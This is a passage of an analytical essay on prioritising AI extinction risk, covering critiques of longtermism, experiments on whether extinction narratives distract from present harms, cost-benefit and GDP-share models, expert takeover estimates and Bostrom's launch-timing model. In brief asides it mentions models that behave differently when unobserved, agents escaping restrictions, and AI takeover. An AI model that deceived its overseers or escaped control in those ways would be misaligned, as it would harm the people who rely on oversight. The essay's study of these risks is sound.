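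Longtermists can also argue that their critics are the ones being unjust. Ignoring a girl because she will be born in 2090 needs a justification, just as ignoring her because of her birthplace would. Critics have better reasons than the date, but each has limits. Effects on her are harder to predict, which justifies a lower estimate of the chance of helping her but doesn't make her life less valuable. She may never be born, but views that disregard her for that reason face the non-identity problem. Companies owe a remedy to people they have injured, which is a strong reason for the companies to pay but a weaker one for a donor who has no stake in them.

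### Who chose the priority

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to a small group's influence over which harms take priority. They were criticising their own field, as researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, though they say not every researcher accepts all three.

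Cremer and Kemp's argument starts from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which would put a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, a much wider group than total utilitarians, and another in which 90% of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men.

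Cremer and Kemp then argue that these values affect the advice researchers give. Ord's *The Precipice* supports research on aligning advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. That makes sense to someone who thinks humanity needs advanced technology to fulfil its potential, but someone content without it might prefer a ban. The approach also suits the people who fund the research. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute's work, Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risks by December 2021. The 2024 version of the paper adds that the approach serves elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

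They recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, and letting a much wider public judge the policies that researchers propose. Extinction would probably stay on the agenda, but Coleman's 2024 survey suggests that Americans would rank it below problems such as healthcare and poverty. A public vote might therefore preserve some of the spending on extinction but no longer make it the top priority.

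One reply is that the donors are spending their own money, and nobody elected the foundations that fund work on present harms either. Another is that people with different values can specialise in different fields. If total utilitarians care unusually strongly about a small field, everyone may be better off letting them run it while others run health, education and policing. This holds only if the field's decisions mostly affect the people who care about them. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's discussion of extreme, ubiquitous surveillance as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. Such surveillance would affect everybody, including people who had never heard of longtermism.

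Longtermists can also argue that democracy leaves out nearly everyone with an interest in survival, because future generations can't vote. This is a fair criticism of any electorate, but it doesn't make donors good representatives of those generations. Donors can't consult future generations either, and their opinions about what those generations would want come from the same narrow group.

In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer didn't know whether the fear was warranted. MacAskill replied with an offer to help fund critics, and a commenter wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". These assurances are evidence that the funders did not plan to retaliate, but researchers who doubt them may still censor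 themselves. The post's proposal to break up big funding bodies would give critics more places to apply, but only the donors could carry it out.

### What alarming headlines do to public concern

The claim about distraction is easier to test, because if it is true, people who hear more about extinction should worry less about everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

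The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

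The headlines about existential threats increased concern about those threats, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

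| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. The experiments therefore provide no consistent evidence that a few alarming stories make people care less about bias or job losses. In the third study, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

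The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from these results that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The participants read five headlines once, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another, but a foundation with $10 million to spend has less left for present harms if it gives more to preventing extinction.

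Campaigners against extinction may have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern about AI rises when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. If campaigners act on this finding, worry about extinction could increase publicity for lesser harms, though publicity meant to build support for preventing extinction may not bring much money to work on those harms.

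### Laws, budgets and careers

Critics who call extinction risk a distraction are often more worried about its effect on governments than on newspaper readers. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for action on actual risks. A House of Lords committee likewise warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms. The review treats the effect on institutions, funding and expertise as unresolved, even after Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

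*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) breaks the claim into steps. According to this argument, talk of existential risk encourages hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems, and these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of the causal links. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does.

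They also note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples show that fear of extinction did not drive present harms off the agenda, but not what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so readers may want to check the choice of examples.

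Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and his colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, much as climate summits give warming priority over habitat loss. That may be a good reason for the choice, but the number of sessions was limited, so giving most of them to existential risk left fewer for present harms.

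Attention to AI's present harms and grants for work on them both grew. Swoboda and his colleagues cite Google search data in which interest in AI ethics rose or held steady as existential risk became more prominent. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Humanity AI pledged $500 million in 2025. But ChatGPT made people more interested in every aspect of AI, so attention and funding might have grown faster without competition from concern about extinction.

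Whether a grant displaced work on present harms depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. Open Philanthropy's longtermist bucket would probably have gone to work on pathogens or stayed invested, and its other buckets paid for work on global health and farm animals. Audits of recruitment software were never a likely alternative. Its AI safety grants have therefore probably taken more money from other causes than from other AI work. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000 at that scale, the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 could have saved about 70,000 lives. A foundation with a fixed technology budget is different, because a new programme on catastrophic risks could directly replace one on discrimination.

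Careers involve a similar choice, since a doctoral student who spends five years on AI control can't spend them studying biased medical software. Gebru told Truthdig's audience that longtermists had once been easy to avoid but now had so much influence over AI that they were preventing her from doing her job. Her testimony is evidence of pressure on researchers, but not of how many changed subject. Comparing narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected fellowship applicants could show how many did, though NunoSempere doubted that funders could learn much about existential risk this way.

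### Audits, incident reports and liability

Some work helps against both kinds of harm. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that attention to present dangers would also counter longer-term ones, citing the example of a flawed, not very intelligent system in control of nuclear weapons. Like Kasirzadeh, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can add to existential risk, but it leaves the size of the effect to later research.

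Auditing is the clearest case of work that serves both causes. A proposal in TIME calls for independent examiners to inspect AI laboratories, and notes that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could in future catch systems that evade human control or copy themselves. Both jobs would require many of the same things, such as legal access to models, protection from retaliation and the power to report findings, but the tests would differ. An auditor looking for bias might compare error rates on photographs of darker and lighter faces, while one looking for deception has to check whether a model behaves differently when nobody appears to be watching. A law that creates auditors therefore helps both causes, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the auditors' time between them.

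Incident reporting could work in a similar way. Suppose companies had to tell a regulator whenever an AI system caused serious harm or disabled one of its safeguards. The regulator might notice that several hospitals had reported the same error, or that agents from different companies had begun to escape their restrictions. Who benefits would depend on the reporting threshold. If companies had to report only events that killed many people or nearly did, a wrongful arrest would go unrecorded.

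Liability is better suited to ordinary harms than to extinction. If a court makes a software company compensate each tenant its program wrongly rejects, the company has a reason to fix the program. The incentive weakens when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million, a hundredth of the expected damage. After extinction, liability could not be enforced at all. Compulsory insurance or extra damages for near misses would strengthen the incentive, but a donor worried mainly about extinction would still want rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

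### Where the agendas conflict

Swoboda and his colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may reduce present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do little to stop an AI system from pursuing its own goals.

Legislators also have to choose which systems to regulate. The bill Newsom vetoed concentrated on the largest models, and he objected that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A recruitment program far from the frontier of AI research can discriminate against thousands of people, and a law limited to the largest models would miss it. A law that covered every model could deal with both problems, but the regulator would have far more systems to examine.

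Efforts to prevent extinction and efforts to reduce present harms conflict most sharply over who may use the most capable models. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, outside researchers can look for bias without asking permission, and small firms depend less on a few suppliers. But the company can't recall the copies if the model turns out to help people make pathogens. Giving access only to approved researchers would reduce that danger, but the company or a government would then decide which critics could examine the model.

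## The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A government can justify building a flood barrier without a theory about unborn people. It estimates how many lives the barrier will save, puts a price on them and compares the total with the cost. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war, counting only the lives of Americans.

### The value of a statistical life

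Most people would refuse to sell their lives at any price, so economists look at how much extra pay people accept for a small added risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,420 a year for jobs that raise their annual chance of dying by one in 10,000. Together they receive $14.2 million a year for a risk that will kill an average of one of them a year. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million. This is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay for more safety.

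The method works only for small risks. It multiplies the chance of death by $14.2 million, so it values escaping a 10% chance of death at $1.42 million, which a typical American could not pay. Researchers usually study risks of about 1 in 10,000, so the method is better suited to valuing a modest cut in extinction risk than the whole risk.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also sets a much lower bar for governments than donors set for themselves. A project that saves American lives for $5 million each passes the government's test, but a donor can save a life abroad for about $5,000.

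US agencies have had to weigh the benefits of major regulations against their costs since 1981, but they don't put a dollar value on every benefit. *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (Cecot, Coglianese and Dudley, 2026) discusses the Environmental Protection Agency's decision in January 2026 to stop putting a dollar value on some health effects of ozone and fine particles. The agency said the values were too uncertain. An agency that treated every uncertain benefit as zero would also reject nearly all spending to prevent AI catastrophe, since estimates of that spending's benefits are far less certain than estimates for air pollution.

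### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

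They propose a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe that kills five billion kills at least five in every nine. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
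2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Leaving out everyone born later lowers the benefit to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. With that lower benefit, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by just under 0.08 percentage points.

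The figure of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. They think 0.5 percentage points is closer to the truth. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, twenty times the cost. Most of the increase comes from the higher estimate of effectiveness.

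### The AI part alone

Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The pandemic work would be worth paying for even if nothing worse than COVID-19 ever happened. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic work costs per year. The package as a whole could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing.

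Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the 0.1 points comes from AI work, but their figures imply a break-even point. If lowering risk by ten basis points is worth $646 billion, lowering it by one is worth about $65 billion. Spending $10 billion on AI safety would then break even if it lowered the decade's risk by 0.15 basis points, or about one chance in 65,000. That is about one part in 700 of the decade's AI risk if Ord's estimate is spread evenly over the century.

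At Greaves and MacAskill's upper limit of $10 billion per basis point, the AI work would return $65 billion, 6.5 times its cost. But their estimate concerned the risk over the whole century. If the same one-basis-point reduction were spread evenly over a hundred years, discounting would shrink the benefit to about $13 billion, and some of that would go to people not yet born, so the AI work would roughly break even for the present generation. If risk reduction were cheaper, or the danger were concentrated in the next ten years, the benefit to the present generation would clearly exceed the cost.

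The calculation also supports only the first $10 billion. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, they put the world's spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, the same annual rate as the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package, so a donor today needs to know what the next billion would achieve.

### How much of the economy?

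The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of its income a society should devote to the problem. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for one period, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The best share to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

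Here *δ* is the probability of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1%, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of what they consume in a year. Jones sets *δ* at 1%, *η* at 0.01 and *V* at 180, values he considers cautious. Their product, 1.8%, is roughly the share of GDP that should go to safety.

In his full model, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years without any spending. He also assumes that safety work can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, discounts the future at 1% a year, and gives no weight to later generations. On these assumptions, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

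Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other values, including risks from zero to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little. Adding future generations equal in number to the present one raised the main result from 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

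These shares conflict with another of Jones's results. He calculates that people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. This happens because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts spending in ten-year periods, and using years for both changes the recommendations.

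| Extinction risk over ten years | Share of GDP in Jones's model | Share with both in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |
| 20% | – | 23.2% |

With consistent units and Jones's other assumptions, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Optimal spending would probably be zero in most of his simulations, since none of them has a risk above 2%. His main result still holds if the risk is ten times as high as he assumed.

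A government facing a 1% risk may still be justified in spending something to reduce it. Jones assumes that spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, reduces the risk by only 25 basis points. That is more than $1.2 trillion per basis point, over 100 times Greaves and MacAskill's upper limit. Shulman and Thornley expect the first projects to achieve far more per dollar than later ones. If so, a $10 billion programme can be worth its cost even when the risk is too low to justify reorganising the economy.

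Other economists recommend large sums. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year even at a p(doom) of 1%, which they take as the low end of expert estimates. Some studies count future generations in full. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), for example, uses a discount rate of zero in its main case and a time horizon on the order of a million years, so it can't show whether the interests of living people alone would justify such spending.

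### Estimates from autumn 2026

Several prominent researchers now give estimates far above Jones's 1%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered current risks low.

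Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the chance of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. A few days earlier, in a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he had described a takeover within three years as "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

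Other groups of experts give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts its expert panel with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano, development at full speed | AI takeover | Three years | About 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
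| Amodei, as the institute reports it | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% |
| The institute's expert panel | AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| The same panel | AI-related catastrophe | By 2050 | 2% |

The rows describe different events. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems make the decisions and people are powerless to stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he doesn't equate a takeover with extinction. Someone who counts only deaths must therefore also estimate how many people a takeover would kill. If half of all takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, a 10% chance of takeover would mean 400 million expected deaths. If only one in ten killed everyone, it would mean 80 million.

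### The dispute over the numbers

Critics doubt that these percentages mean much. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) mocks the habit of making up a number when a question has too many parts to keep in mind. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's figure has no data behind it and that its precision makes a guess look authoritative. Such figures also change easily when people repeat them. Shendruk, for example, describes Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

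Governments need numerical estimates even if they are disputed, because a government that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were negligible or impossible to reduce. But an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of thirty can't determine whether the right budget is 5% or 15% of GDP.

Recent forecasts of AI progress give some reason to distrust the low estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. An estimate that assumes slow progress should therefore rise. But predicting AI's capabilities is a different skill from predicting whether it will kill people,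 so this record doesn't show that Hubinger or Amodei is right about extinction.

Concern among AI researchers is widespread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. People can support a slowdown for many reasons, so the survey is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

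The case for a modest programme holds even at the lowest figure in the table. If AI has a 0.3% chance of killing five billion people by the end of the decade, a $10 billion programme breaks even by reducing that risk by about one two-hundredth. The case for spending a large share of GDP requires an estimate closer to Hubinger's.

### What a high risk can replace

The argument from the size of the future multiplies a small change in probability by an enormous population. A higher risk can do some of the same work:

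expected lives saved = share of the risk removed × risk × people at stake.

Suppose a $10 billion programme removes 1% of the risk of extinction from AI, and only the eight billion people now alive count. If the risk is 0.1%, the low figure Greaves and MacAskill used, the programme saves 80,000 lives at $125,000 each, which is far more than malaria nets cost per life saved. If the risk is 10%, it saves eight million lives at $1,250 each, which is less than nets cost. At a risk of 0.1%, the programme would match that result only if 800 billion lives were at stake, because raising the risk a hundredfold has the same effect as making the population a hundred times larger.

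Donors with no interest in distant generations may put AI safety first, without counting 10¹⁶ future lives, if they believe that the danger from AI is several percent within a decade and that money can remove a reasonable share of it.

The second belief is as important as the first. Lowering extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 present lives whether the total risk is 1% or 50%. A higher total strengthens the case for funding only if it makes each basis point cheaper to remove, and the risk may be high because the problem is hard. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That could mean safety research is badly needed, or that another billion dollars of it would change little.

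By itself, a high risk of extinction also can't give prevention as much priority as longtermism does. Raising the risk from 0.1% to certainty multiplies the expected loss of life by a thousand, but counting 10¹⁶ lives instead of eight billion multiplies it by more than a million.

### The ranking without future people

If only people now alive count, Disaster A (a 1% chance of killing everyone) causes 80 million expected deaths and Disaster B (a 50% chance of killing 10 million) causes 5 million. Extinction still comes first, but by 16 to 1 instead of the ratio of about 2,000 to 1 when future people also count.

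The order is now easier to reverse. B is worse if A's probability is below about 0.06%, and serious forecasters could disagree about whether it is that low. When future lives were counted, B was worse only if A's probability was below about 0.0005%.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, like Torres's view, treats killing most people as almost as bad as killing everyone. In their calculation, Shulman and Thornley count an event that kills five billion people as a full global catastrophe even if survivors are left to rebuild, and they give extinction no extra weight.

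Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is a hundred times that from nuclear war, but the gap is much smaller when measured in expected deaths among people alive today. If an existential catastrophe from AI would kill all eight billion people, a 10% chance of one means 800 million expected deaths. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill five billion, a 5% chance of one means 250 million, so the ratio is about three to one. If half of the AI catastrophes would leave people alive but powerless, the ratio falls to 1.6 to one, and a donor might easily find better opportunities in preventing nuclear war.

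Refuges are harder to justify by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A bunker that lets a few thousand people survive and rebuild could be extremely valuable to a longtermist, but it saves hardly any of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could still build some if citizens were willing to pay for them. The Justice Department has already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it.

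Shulman and Thornley think that, apart from building refuges, a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one guided by strong longtermism. Both would fund the most effective projects, and the others a longtermist would add partly duplicate them. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only a quarter of a point more. If they are right, the choice between the two philosophies makes little difference to the first AI safety grants and matters more as the budget grows.

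Work on present harms can compete in this comparison, though it could not when 10¹⁶ future lives were counted. Suppose a $2 million audit finds that a program used in American hospitals misses heart attacks in women, and fixing it saves 20 lives, at $100,000 each. If reducing extinction risk by one basis point costs $10 billion, that is about $300,000 per American life saved, so a US agency that counted only Americans should fund the audit first. A donor who counts everyone should choose AI safety, which costs $12,500 per life worldwide, unless the audit could save more than 160 people. At $1 billion per basis point, the agency should also fund AI safety first. The audit still has the advantage that hospitals could check afterwards whether fewer women had died.

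## If only people now alive count

The calculations so far include the people AI could kill but not those it could save. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical causes. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, each day of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented. A longtermist can treat those deaths as a tiny loss compared with the value of the future. Someone who counts only people now alive can't, so giving up longtermism may change which policies a donor supports as well as how much extinction matters to them.

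Bostrom (2026) analyzes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery and will die fairly soon without it. He thinks this comparison is better than the common one to Russian roulette.

### Launch or never launch

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

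(1 − *x*) × life expectancy after a successful launch > life expectancy now.

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy now at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that after a successful launch, everyone would permanently face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%.

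Other assumptions lower the break-even risk. The first two figures below are Bostrom's, and the rest come from applying the same condition to his later assumptions.

| Assumptions about life after a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounting later years at 3% a year | 44% |
| As above, and life is twice as good | 72% |
| As above, and extra years are worth less the more one has | 61% |

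Discounting makes the largest difference to the 1,400-year case. At 3% a year, 40 years of life shrink to the equivalent of 18 and 1,400 years shrink to 33, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as a normal one instead of 35 times as much. The last row takes into account that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

### How long to wait

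Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. If the risk is 20%, launching now gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years of life. In Bostrom's model, one person in forty dies each year before launch, so a year's delay reduces that average by about 28 years, partly offset by the one year people live while they wait. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about two percentage points.

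If the risk starts at *p* and research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the best wait in years is

(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). When the formula gives a negative number, the model recommends launching immediately. The table shows the best wait when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above.

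| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years are worth less the more one has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Very slow research can also favour an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the undiscounted model is to launch at once. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt this version and found one misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

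The model's death rate is a more serious problem. It assumes that one person in forty dies each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million. Most people alive today are young and will die decades from now, so far fewer than one in forty will die next year, even though they have an average of 40 years left. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 11 years. That is an upper limit, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait is probably several years.

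Bostrom also considers giving priority to the worse off, but doesn't quantify it. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many will die before a late launch, so he thinks this priority favours an earlier date. The same priority would favour a later date if life beyond about seventy added little value, because the young would then have the most to lose. He rejects that view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

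### Fast, then a short pause

So far, safety research in the model has progressed at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In his illustrative scenarios, research on earlier systems removes 5% or 10% of the risk each year. Work on the finished system removes 30% in roughly the first three and a half months, then a quarter of the remaining risk over the following year. Pausing for 1.3 years once the system is finished therefore nearly halves the risk. At 5% a year, research on earlier systems would take more than twelve years to do the same.

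He concludes that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before they put it into general use. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

Hurrying can raise the risk of extinction. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, superintelligence is 20 years away, and early research removes 5% of the risk each year. If developers could build the system immediately, then under the model they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. If the system arrived on schedule and they paused for 11 months, the risk at launch would be about 10%. Under the model, launching almost 20 years sooner therefore justifies 16 extra percentage points of extinction risk. The model also relies on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed.

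### Six months or 10 million years

In 2003 Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In his 2026 model, when the risk is 20% and nobody discounts later years, one percentage point is worth a delay of about six months. The results are consistent because the 2003 argument counted everyone who might ever live, and they lose almost nothing if space settlement starts a little later. The 2026 model counts only people alive now, who may die during the delay.

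A longtermist still has some reason not to delay superintelligence forever, because another catastrophe could destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the protection it could give from threats such as bioweapons. Ord's estimates imply that existential risks other than AI add up to about 0.07% a year. If that figure replaces the death rate as the harm of waiting, and research cuts the risk from AI, initially 20%, by a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is about 32 years. By then the risk from AI would be below 0.7%.

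Bostrom's new argument leaves the interests of future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He told a commenter that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view confined to existing people, though it might deserve a place in a more complex view. He also wrote that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", because nobody can simply choose a launch date and a badly run pause could do harm. For example, a moratorium with an exception for national security could shift AI work to the military, and one that let computing power accumulate could end in a sudden leap.

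### Killing 97% so that 3% live long

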